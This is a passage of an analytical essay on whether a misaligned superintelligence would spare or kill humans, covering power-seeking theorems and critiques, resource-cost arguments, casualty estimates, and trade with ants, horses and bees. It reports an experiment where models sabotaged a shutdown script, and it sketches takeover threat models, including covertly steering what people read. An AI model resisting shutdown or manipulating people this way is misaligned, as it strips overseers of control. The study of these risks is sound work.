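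His change of mind is evidence against relying on the theorem, but it weakens Omohundro's argument less, because that argument requires only that a system pursue some goal, whatever the goal's origin, and not that it want reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) uses the theorem but leaves open whether today's most advanced models represent being shut down as a loss at all.

### From an incentive to a catastrophe

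Philosophers have also asked how much follows if the theorems are right. According to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Dmitri Gallow found that agents with randomly chosen desires tend towards only three things: keeping their options open, keeping their current goals, and leaving less to chance. Keeping one's goals is also on Bostrom's list, but Gallow did not find a tendency to acquire resources. The tendencies he did find make some choices more likely without guaranteeing them. Gallow adds that getting rid of humans could close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

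That last point would be little comfort to most people, since a system could keep the option of dealing with humans by keeping a few hundred of them. Gallow's main result is more important, because it shows that we can't infer that an agent will acquire resources just from the fact that it has desires. We have to know something about what it wants. But people don't choose goals for AI at random. Companies want systems that can finish long and difficult tasks, and money, computers and energy tend to be useful for those. Companies also try to give their systems decent values, so knowing more about how people build AI could make the danger look either greater or smaller.

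In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney also finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the idea will help much with prediction. It isn't always clear which of two agents has more power. If one has more money and the other more computers, which is better placed depends on their goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful and asks whether agents would go to catastrophic lengths to get it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Many people want more money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power until humanity has permanently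 lost control of its future, and Thorstad thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that agents would go that far.

Thorstad stays out of the bank because he cares about the people he would be robbing. So his objection is to the premise that nothing in the system's goal protects humans. If that premise were true, the system would lack the values that hold him back. Hawking's dam builder may well share all of Thorstad's scruples and never steal from anyone, but he still floods the anthill because those scruples don't cover ants. He doesn't need to want power over the ants to do this.

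Thorstad doubts that a well-trained system would leave humans out in this way. People who worry about AI often cite systems that learned the wrong goal, such as one that was trained to open chests with keys but started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that language models understand far more about what people want. He told GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

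The answer is evidence against an older version of the worry, in which a machine takes a short instruction literally because it doesn't know what people meant. But it is weaker evidence about what a system would do, because an AI might know perfectly well what people wanted and still not do it, as Turner wrote in his thesis. Similarly, when a politician explains in an interview why bribery is wrong, voters learn that he knows the right answer, but they learn much less about whether he takes bribes.

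Thorstad's separate objection to Turner's theorem is that counting rearrangements of rewards doesn't tell us how an agent will behave. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would produce many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

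He also points out that designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent could only count sheep in various ways and could never leave. If Dreamland had enough states, the theorem would imply that most reward functions favour going there, which would be an easy fix for the danger. Someone might reply that an intelligent agent wouldn't be tempted, because it would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same. But then the number of states isn't what matters, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

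This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares in the same way, because they never count goals. Their theorem covers any single agent that is indifferent to a region and could use what is there. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad objects that their model mostly shows how an agent would trade one thing it values against another. That is a fair description, so we can use the model to work out what to expect from a system that is indifferent to humans, but not whether a real system would be indifferent.

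### Systems with many goals

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that real agents don't maximise a single score. He draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who argued that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A person at home wants to be warm, fed, rested and not too lonely, and doesn't add these up into one number. Heylighen argues that no computer could calculate such a score for the real world, because the number of possible combinations grows too fast. Even 30 variables with two possible values each have more than a billion combinations. He concludes that instrumental convergence doesn't arise without a complete score to maximise. He also argues that language models have no drive of their own, because their goals come from their users.

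Having many goals doesn't make resources useless to an agent. Humans have no complete score to maximise either, and they still build dams. Living things, Heylighen's own example of agents with many values, compete for resources because they need a constant supply of food and energy to keep their variables within limits.

Heylighen's argument does suggest that such an agent might want less. A householder who wants the living room at 20 degrees has no use for the fuel to heat it to 200. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, which always wants more resources, an agent with limits like these wants only enough. But "enough" could still be a great deal if the agent had large projects or wanted to be very sure that nothing would go wrong. Another problem, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention, is that building a second system that maximises might be an easy way for an agent to get a result that is good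 enough.

The problem remains even when users supply the goals, since a user can ask for something that takes a lot of resources. A builder following someone else's plans can flood an anthill just as easily. It helps if the system stops when the user is satisfied or tells it to stop, and whether it would do so depends partly on its training.

AI Impacts makes a more modest version of the objection. Companies will want AI that gets things done, and people call such systems "goal-directed". But these systems may not be goal-directed in the way that would lead them to try to control everything. An assistant that reliably books flights is pursuing a goal, and that doesn't necessarily mean it would buy the airline to guarantee a seat. A lot depends on how hard future systems push for their goals, and on whether they push harder as their tasks get longer.

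### What models have done in experiments

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested some of this on existing models in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models access to a computer and a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could edit the shutdown script, which was on the same computer.

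In an early round, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 7 of 100. The highest sabotage rate for any combination of model and instructions was 97%. The results depended heavily on the wording. Models resisted more often when the message suggested that they would never run again, which looks like self-preservation. Many other models rarely or never resisted.

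The researchers had asked the models to finish the problems, and the shutdown would have stopped them, so the models may simply have misjudged which instruction mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they clearly told the models they tested that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared.

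Their result makes it unlikely that those models had a strong wish to survive. It is less reassuring about instrumental convergence, because Omohundro never said that a system would value survival for its own sake. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish some maths problems is treating staying on as a means to an end, which is roughly what he predicted. But the models stopped doing this when told plainly that the shutdown came first, and a system with the unyielding goal he had in mind would not have stopped. Training might also have taught the models to work around obstacles in general, without any reasoning about survival. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations well, and developers have since replaced the models it tested, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

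## What it would cost a superintelligence to spare humans

People leave most anthills alone because clearing them would take more trouble than the ground is worth. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an anthill is a region that yields fewer resources than it takes to seize, so the ants survive even though nobody cares about them. Some people expect humans to survive a superintelligence for the same reason. They argue that the solar system is enormous, and a machine that could mine asteroids and collect sunlight in space might leave one inhabited planet alone. Yudkowsky and Soares hear this argument so often that they address it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 5*.

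### Taking the forests and the sun

Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, replies that an indifferent system could take both Earth and the rest of the solar system. He argues that it would have reason to use Earth's plants and animals even though the sun holds far more energy, because, by the same criterion as in his model with Benson-Tilsen, it would get more energy out of them than it spent. Animals eat plants and each other for the same reason.

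A superintelligence could also kill everyone indirectly, by surrounding the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leaving Earth to freeze. Soares thinks either reason is enough, and he adds another, that humans might build a second superintelligence.

Living things contain very little energy compared with what the sun gives off. Soares guesses, from memory, that burning a square metre of the living world would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that were true of the whole planet, all life on Earth would hold about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in ten days. But Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so the sun gives off that much energy in about 0.0004 seconds. A system that had already surrounded the sun with solar collectors would gain almost no energy by burning the forests.

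Soares argues that the system would burn them because they are available at the start, before there are any collectors. The extra energy would largely save time, letting the system think and build a little faster and so send probes to other galaxies a little sooner. Yudkowsky made much the same argument on the podcast Bankless, according to its *Transcript*, saying that the system could colonise the universe slightly earlier.

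### The price of Earth's sunlight

Earth's share of the sun's light is easy to work out. Imagine a sphere centred on the sun, with Earth on its surface. All the sun's light passes through the sphere, and Earth blocks a small disc of it. If r is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the sun, then

share = πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and orbits about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. A superintelligence that left Earth this light and collected all the rest would give up that fraction of the available solar energy.

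The amount of sunlight a superintelligence would actually give up to keep Earth lit would depend on how it arranged its collectors. The sun is over a hundred times as wide as Earth, so collectors near the sun would have to leave a gap much wider than the planet and keep it lined up as Earth moved. At Mercury's distance, the gap would let through only about 14 millionths of the sun's light, and collectors further out could catch most of what missed Earth.

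Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), accepts that sparing humans would take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources, but argues that this doesn't give it a reason to spare them. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion at the time. The same share of his fortune is $77, and he won't send someone $77 just because they ask.

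Yudkowsky says Arnault won't spend even a small sum on a goal that doesn't interest him. Rich people do give money away, and Yudkowsky isn't accusing Arnault of never doing any good. But if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them. There are far more than three billion things he could pay for, so any particular stranger would be unlikely to get $77.

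The Arnault comparison is a good answer to anyone who relies on the size of the solar system alone. But if Arnault wanted even slightly to help the stranger, he could do it without noticing the cost. Yudkowsky accepts this, and points out that a system that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 billion watts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Growing food would take more, but one planet would still be enough.

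Yudkowsky argues that commercial incentives work against a system that would collect a few gigawatts and then stop. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that keep trying when a problem is hard, and he thinks that training them to do so also makes them less likely to settle for a small amount of energy. This is a reason to expect some ambitious systems, but a system can work hard at a problem without wanting unlimited energy, as Heylighen's householder can work hard to get the living room to 20 degrees.

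### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on Soares's post that Soares should have put numbers on what an AI would gain by killing humans. He guessed that it could increase its resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. With so little to gain, even a very slight preference for humans to live or die would decide whether the AI spared them.

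To show how small these fractions are, Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods that most people don't believe in, and many other things that do little for the people paying. He didn't see how anyone could be confident that an AI would care less about the civilisation that made it than people care about these things.

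Christiano wasn't saying that people would be safe. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at roughly 50%, and thought three causes of mass death more likely than complete indifference:

- Powerful AI systems might fight one another, and need to build quickly or seize what humans have in order to win.
- A weaker system might kill many people while taking over, either to carry out a threat or because it had no other reliable way to stop them resisting.
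- A system might want something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre, or it might be impatient or simply dislike people.

These three scenarios differ a lot from Hawking's story of a dam that floods an anthill. In the first two, the system kills people because it is in a conflict with them, and in the third it is often not indifferent to Earth or the people on it. If Christiano is right, Hawking's story describes one of the less likely ways for an AI to kill everyone.

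Soares replied that his post was only about a system that didn't care about humans at all, and that he had other reasons for expecting an AI not to care. He also said he wasn't highly confident that humans would be denied even a small future, perhaps on a converted asteroid or in a zoo kept by aliens. So the two largely agree about what a completely indifferent system would do, and disagree mostly about how likely such a system is.

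### Why a delay could cost more than the energy

Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industry are a more plausible danger than the Dyson sphere. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. If machines on Earth gave off a tenth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the sun, the surface would warm by six or seven degrees. That would take nearly 700 times as much energy as people use now, but an economy that doubled every year would reach that level in under ten years.

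A superintelligence could spare humans by building more slowly or by moving its industry into space first. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping humans alive would probably slow the system's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He expects this delay to be the main disadvantage to the system.

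A superintelligence that sets off into space later can reach fewer galaxies, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach. Greenblatt puts the loss from such a delay at well under a billionth of everything the system could eventually have. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on another site, he estimates that giving humans an entire star for good would take much less than one part in 10²⁰. Even if the delay lost only a hundredth of a billionth, a patient system would therefore lose over a billion times as much from the delay as from giving up the star.

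How much a superintelligence would have to give up also depends on what it aims to preserve. It would give up the least by scanning people's brains and keeping them as computer simulations, which many people would regard as death. Keeping their bodies alive in shelters would require it to give up more, and keeping Earth as it is would require more still. Greenblatt suggests that a system could build at full speed until it could make shelters, then pause for perhaps a month to move people in. A system with only a slight preference for keeping humans alive might therefore shelter them but still boil the oceans.

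These calculations assume that the system is patient. If it valued results 10% less for each year it waited, it would lose nearly 1% of the total value by waiting a month, millions of times more than a billionth. Greenblatt adds that an impatient system would be less interested in taking over the world, since most of the rewards would come much later.

Competition can make speed more important even to a patient system. Suppose two AI systems have equal industry, and each doubles its industry every week. If one stops growing for a week to move people into shelters, its rival becomes twice its size, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. After a four-week pause, its share would be one-seventeenth. Without a rival, it would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually obtain by pausing for the same four weeks.

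In this example, both systems might care slightly about people and still destroy them, because stopping first would be too risky for either system. They could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, if each could check that the other had paused. But such an agreement might not protect humans. One commenter on Soares's post points out that several AIs could divide up the universe peacefully and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

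Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If so, that system would have less need to hurry once it had won, and Christiano's first route to mass death would be less likely. This would help humans only if the winner cared about them at least slightly.

### A dollar for every atom

The value given up by sparing something can also rise over time. In an online argument about ants and superintelligence, one person claimed that people leave anthills alone only because they can't yet do much with them. An anthill contains carbon and silicon, which a superintelligence could turn into computers. He claimed that the superintelligence's economy would grow by at least 33% a year, and so would be worth a dollar for every atom in the solar system in less than 300 years.

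The solar system has about 10⁵⁷ atoms, nearly all of them in the sun. The world economy today produces roughly $100 trillion a year, or $10¹⁴, so it would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴³. At 33% a year, that takes

ln(10⁴³) / ln(1.33) = 99.0 / 0.285 ≈ 350 years

The claim is therefore about 50 years too early. After 300 years the economy would be worth only about a dollar for every 700,000 atoms. An error of a factor of a thousand in the number of atoms would change the answer by only 24 years. If the 33% compounds continuously, which comes to 39% a year, the economy would reach a dollar per atom after almost exactly 300 years.

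The growth rate matters much more. At 3% a year, closer to the world economy's current rate, the same growth would take more than 3,000 years. Growth of 33% a year would have to continue for three and a half centuries. If energy use grew as fast as the economy at that rate, the system would need the sun's entire output after about 108 years. The economy would then have to grow by a further factor of more than 10²⁹ over the next 240 years, but even at the speed of light the system could reach fewer than a million stars in that time. Nearly all of that growth would have to come from getting more value out of each unit of energy, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

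Even if the calculation were right, it wouldn't show that the system would take the anthill. A dollar per atom is an average over the whole solar system, and one more atom of hydrogen might be worth much less. The system would also be richer by the same factor, so the atoms in people's bodies would still be the same tiny share of its wealth. Whether the higher price would matter depends on whether the system is willing to give up a certain share of its wealth for people or only a fixed amount.

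### Whether a slight preference is enough

Suppose one landowner will set aside a thousandth of her land for a public footpath, however much the land is worth. Another values a footpath on his land at £50. If a developer offers each of them £1 million for the strip of land, she keeps the path and he sells it. Both care slightly about walkers, but only her kind of caring still protects the path when the price of the land rises.

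In the discussion of Greenblatt's estimates, a critic objected that even if sparing Earth meant giving up only a billionth of the reachable galaxies, that might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI that slightly preferred humans to exist might still prefer the galaxy. The critic compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than making 1% of her fruit apples.

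Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large those are. He thinks this is a natural way for a mind to care, because people often do it. Even people who want to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics replied that people might be unusual in this respect. Greenblatt agreed that an AI that cared only about how all matter ended up arranged would have no reason to keep existing people alive, but he didn't think it obvious that advanced systems would be like that. His definition makes his position consistent, but it also means that liking humans a little isn't enough unless the system cares in this particular way.

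Yudkowsky and Soares think that making an AI care slightly about humans is about as hard as making it care fully. In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky compared this to writing an operating system that behaves like Windows 11 only a small fraction of the time, since the programmers would still have to write all of Windows 11. The comparison works if caring about humans is complicated and developers have to specify it exactly. It works less well if an AI picks up its values messily from examples, as Christiano expects. The AI might then come to care slightly about humans without anyone specifying how, as a child who grows up in a French-speaking town may learn some French without being taught.

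Christiano's main evidence is that humans care slightly about weaker creatures, even though humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind. He also notes that developers train AI systems to imitate people and behave kindly, which might make the systems at least somewhat kind. One example is weak evidence, as his critics say, but it is still evidence against near-certainty that an AI would have no kindness at all. Soares himself mentions the horses that remain now that cars have replaced them, and most of those are there because some people like horses.

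An AI that cared slightly about humans might still not give them what they want. A child who wants a pet may be happy with a soft toy, which is cheaper and never gets ill. Similarly, an AI with a slight preference for human company might prefer to make something that resembled humans but suited it better. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, but he counts replacing humans with such a copy as killing them. Christiano thinks people who try to help an animal usually notice if it hates the help, and then try something else. An AI that cared about what humans wanted could do the same by asking them.

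A superintelligence might also spare humans because it could one day meet aliens who would reward it, or because of what it thinks distant civilisations would do in return, even if it never met them. A contributor to *Confusion in What mildest scenario do you consider doom?* passes on the suggestion that sparing humans would take few resources and would show other superintelligences that it was willing to cooperate. Another view in the same thread is that those who are powerless and in the way end up dead. Both views are guesses, since nobody has met such beings.

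### Estimates of how many people would die

In a 2025 essay, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their consent so drastically that they would think it as bad as dying.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
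|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 4% | An 8% chance of very many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry has not already caused extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points, bringing the expected share of people who die to about half.

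The figure for industrial expansion depends on whether an AI would care even slightly about keeping humans alive. Greenblatt put the chance that it would have at least a small reason to do so at about 85%, whether out of kindness or in the hope of a reward. If it had such a reason, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the reason wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing others, or never got round to sparing humans. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, his "around a 70% chance" that a small reason exists and is enough.

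In later replies in the discussion, he was a little less optimistic. He gave about a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to use a ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. He gave about a 75% chance that outside rewards would be enough, provided that the AI cared about such deals and nobody offered it more to do something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost the same as before. But he agreed that they were linked, and the 75% depends on those conditions, so the combined chance should be lower. He had earlier given about a 25% chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people. He raised this to about a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity, and left the chance of something like extinction at about 25%.

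He had changed his estimates before. In 2023, below Soares's post, he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after taking over at 50%, then lowered it to about 20%. No experiment prompted these changes, and he describes the 2025 essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The estimates help show which assumptions matter most, but they aren't measurements.

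Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), objects that middle outcomes are unlikely. He argues that if the oceans began to boil, people would fight back desperately and either stop the AI early or become a threat it had a reason to exterminate. He compares this to air crashes, which mostly kill nobody or everybody. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence leads to extinction or leaves only a few people alive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include futures in which no AI takes over. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die.

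Resistance could make people a target, but Levin's argument is weaker if the system is so far ahead that resistance would barely hinder it. It could then move people into shelters against their will, as wardens move animals out of a valley before a reservoir fills.

Soares and Greenblatt both say the exact death toll matters little to what people should do now, because losing control of the future would be a disaster even if everyone lived. Most people probably care more than this suggests about whether they and their families survive. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online poll from December 2025, found that about 80% of its 21 respondents didn't count humans losing power as "doom". One of Soares's critics therefore argued that a warning that everyone will die should be accurate, just as climate campaigners shouldn't claim that missing an emissions target will kill everybody.

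## Why people do not trade with ants, and whether an AI would trade with people

A superintelligence that did not care about people might still keep them alive if they could do something useful for it. A common reply is "we don't trade with ants", meaning that people are so much stronger and cleverer than ants that they can take anything ants have without bargaining.

Grace (2023) thinks this is wrong about ants. They own almost nothing worth taking, but they could do a lot of useful work that nobody can force them to do. She lists nearly twenty jobs, such as clearing the insides of pipes, carrying glue to a crack, checking a wall for smoke or digging a tunnel under a garden. Ants could also leave the kitchen, so that people wouldn't need to kill them.

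### A million ants for $5 a day

Grace estimated what it would cost to hire ants to clean the floor of a small cafeteria:

1. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms. That much sugar costs around $3.
2. Ants can find food for themselves, so an employer might have to offer more than their keep. She raises the pay to $5.
3. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip the flesh from a dead animal. If it takes three weeks over a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it carries away about 70 grams a day.
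4. The crumbs that fall in a small cafeteria in a day probably weigh less than one bread roll, or about 50 grams.

So a colony could clear the floor for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

Grace makes clear that most of these inputs are guesses. She took the ants' appetite from what she calls a random website, chose $5 and three weeks herself, and guessed the weight of the crumbs. She also doesn't say how many ants are in the meat ant colony, so it may not contain the million she is feeding. At $35 an hour, $5 pays a person for less than nine minutes, so the ants are cheaper only if sweeping the floor takes longer than that. But Grace chose a job that people find easy. Ants would have a much bigger advantage cleaning the outside of a skyscraper, where a human cleaner needs ropes and insurance.

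If ants could do all this, something else must stop people from hiring them, and Grace thinks it is a lack of communication. People can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay for it. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand an offer, or the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. Even a simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden if every ant leaves the house, would help both sides.

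A superintelligence could talk to people, so the communication barrier that prevents people from trading with ants wouldn't apply. Grace argues that even if its thoughts were as far beyond people as human thoughts are beyond ants, the two could still trade, because trade needs only a few shared concepts and people would understand "move over there and you won't be harmed."

She also points out that people could eventually be less useful to an AI than ants could be to people, because ants can do many things that people can't, while an AI might eventually do everything that people can. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep some niche uses for a while.

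Communication also explains less than Grace suggests, because people communicate well with some animals and still rarely trade with them. A sheepdog understands its commands and does work worth far more than its food. But the farmer owns the dog, decides what it gets, and can replace it if it is bad with sheep. Two sides that can talk can make a deal, but the stronger side may still prefer to give orders.

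### Weaver ants in the orchard

People have long put ants to work. Weaver ants live in trees and hunt insects, including many that damage fruit. The first written record of people using a predator against pests, from AD 304, concerns these ants (Van Mele 2008, *A historical review of research on the weaver ant Oecophylla*). In China and northern Burma, people collected the nests and sold them to citrus farmers, who built bamboo bridges so the ants could walk between trees. PestNet's *Green weaver ant* describes how farmers move nests into their trees and link the branches with canes or rope, and reports that the ants can also control the four main pests of cashew.

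This is a trade between people, since the farmer pays whoever collected the nest. The ants do benefit, because the bridges let them reach more trees and so more prey. But they don't hunt in return for the bridges, and they would hunt in a wild tree too. They can't ask for a better bridge or stop work if the farmer takes it down.

The farmers get useful work from ants without trading with them. They change the ants' surroundings so that what the ants do anyway helps the crop. An AI might get what it wanted from people in the same way, by changing what they read or which jobs were available, without negotiating. People would be more likely than ants to notice and object, but they might not notice if the AI did it well.

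### How both sides can gain when one is better at everything

Grace's worry about an AI that can do everything better has a well-known answer from the economist David Ricardo. He showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing every good. The gains come from comparative advantage. A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than its trading partner does.

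Suppose an AI and a group of people both produce machine designs and zinc:

| | Designs per hour | Tonnes of zinc per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 |
| People | 1 | 10 |

The AI produces designs a hundred times as fast as people do, and zinc twice as fast. But for each tonne of zinc, the AI gives up five designs, while people give up only a tenth of a design, so people have a comparative advantage in zinc.

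Suppose each side works for ten hours and, without trade, spends five on each good. With trade, the AI moves one hour from zinc to designs, and people move three hours from designs to zinc. The AI then gives people 50 designs for 25 tonnes of zinc.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 500 designs, 100 tonnes | 550 designs, 105 tonnes |
| People | 5 designs, 50 tonnes | 52 designs, 55 tonnes |

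Both sides end up with more of both goods. This would still be true if the AI were a million times as good at designs, so some people conclude that a superintelligence would always have a reason to keep people around.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the example compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes this point with an evil version of Ricardo, in whose model the dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. The dictator would still want each country to make what it is relatively good at, but might give the Portuguese nothing in return. Ricardo's result assumes that each side owns itself and can refuse a bad deal.

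Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic of comparative advantage also depends on the assumption that everyone's labour will continue to exist. The people digging zinc have to eat, and their food takes land and sunlight that the AI could use for something else. He thinks it would be odd if people could turn $77 of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wanted than the superintelligence could.

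The example also gives the AI only ten hours, but an AI that could run more copies of itself might not have to choose between designs and zinc. The economist Noah Smith has argued that something, such as the supply of chips, will probably always limit the number of AIs, so they will be busy with their most valuable work and leave other jobs to people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that an AI's work may be better as well as faster. Few patients would choose a human surgeon because the AI surgeon had more important work. A limit on chips also doesn't help people much if AIs and people need the same electricity and land.

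Some economists are more hopeful about work. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people will own the AIs and spend some of their new wealth on things that other people make. It accepts, though, that comparative advantage guarantees that a person can find work, but not that it will pay enough to eat. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks the strongest reason to expect human jobs to last is that people want to deal with other people. Both arguments depend on people being the customers, and a superintelligence that answered to nobody would have no particular reason to prefer human workers.

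### When taking pays better than trading

Whether trade protects people depends on what the AI would get by taking their resources instead. In the zinc example, the AI gained 50 designs and 5 tonnes of zinc from trade. It can make 50 designs in the time it needs to produce 10 tonnes of zinc, so its total gain was worth 15 tonnes of zinc.

Now suppose the AI could clear the people off their land and fill it with machines that would produce 40 tonnes in the same ten hours. If clearing the land costs the equivalent of 20 tonnes, it gains 20 by seizing it and only 15 by trading, so it seizes the land. If clearing it costs 30, seizing the land gains only 10, and it trades. Trade beats seizure only when

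G > V − C

where G is what the AI gains from trade, V is the value of what it could seize, and C is the cost of seizing it. This is much like the condition in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, except that the gains from trade do the job that caring about the region did there.

The AI has to compare the two over the same length of time, because it clears the land only once but the machines go on producing zinc. Even if the AI lost 100 tonnes of zinc by clearing the land, the machines would give it 25 tonnes more than trade did every ten hours, so it would make up the loss after forty hours. A patient AI would have good reason to accept that initial loss.

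People can lower G by being unreliable. If a human worker saves the AI $100 a day but has a 1% chance each day of doing $20,000 of damage, the AI loses $100 a day on average by employing him. An AI that had taken over against people's wishes would have reason to worry about such damage. People could raise G by selling something other than labour, such as access to the chips the AI runs on.

A stronger group can trade with a weaker one and also take from it. European settlers in North America bought furs from Native Americans for generations, and they also took most of their land. Trade made many settlers richer than leaving Native Americans alone would have, but taking the land often made them even richer.

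Soares objects that once an AI can rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner, it will do that instead of trading with them. It might even build a machine that does the work without pay. He makes the same point about cows, which people keep partly because nobody can yet turn a cow's raw materials into something more useful than a cow.

The atoms are probably the least important part of this objection, since a human body contains little that an AI couldn't find in a hillside. The objection works just as well if the AI leaves people's bodies alone and gives their land and electricity to machines. But the machines must be cheap enough to justify both building them and removing the people. That seems likely for a superintelligence with mature robots, and much less likely for an AI that still relied on people to run its power stations. People might try to bargain for a share of the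 future while the AI still relied on them. They would then face a commitment problem, since the AI could break its promise once it no longer needed them.

### Horses and bees

Horses worked for people for about 6,000 years before becoming largely obsolete, so a long and useful partnership is weak evidence that the partnership will last. In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, Lowenstein uses this history to argue that people could benefit from AI at first and become obsolete later.

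Horses stayed in demand long after some people in the nineteenth century expected canals, railways or even bicycles to replace them. Railways took over long journeys, but they carried so many more people and goods that demand for horses at either end rose. Demand fell only when machines could do nearly everything that horses did, which required tractors and lorries as well as cars, and decent roads to the farms.

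The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of about 87%. By 1958 the country was much richer and moved far more goods. Brynjolfsson remarks that even if people's demand for transport grew without limit, it would do little to raise the demand for horses.

Many people were fond of horses, but not enough to keep feeding tens of millions of them. Lowenstein attributes the fall in horse numbers to the land needed to grow their feed, which farmers could now use for other things. A 2023 survey found about 6.7 million horses in the country, according to EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*, so numbers seem to have recovered somewhat now that people keep horses mostly for pleasure, but there are still far fewer than when people needed them for work.

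The comparison with horses isn't exact. People bred horses for work, and the number of horses fell by an average of about 5% a year, slowly enough that breeding fewer foals could explain much of the decline, though many horses did go to slaughter. People decide for themselves whether to have children. They also own land, vote and make plans, and unlike horses, they can foresee being replaced by machines and invest in the companies that make them. But these advantages protect people only while somebody enforces their property rights or they can defend those rights themselves.

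Bees are a more hopeful comparison than ants, because people still need them despite being far more powerful. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that self-interest also gives people a reason to protect bees from other threats.

But beekeepers don't really trade with bees either. They calm the hive with smoke, take honey, feed the bees syrup in its place, and replace queens that perform poorly. Sensible beekeepers leave the colony enough food to survive the winter because they want honey the next year. Bees are also still the cheapest way to pollinate an orchard. If someone invented a cheap pollinating machine, beekeepers would have less reason to keep so many hives, just as farmers with tractors had less reason to keep horses.

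### Whether a patient AI would tax people instead of robbing them

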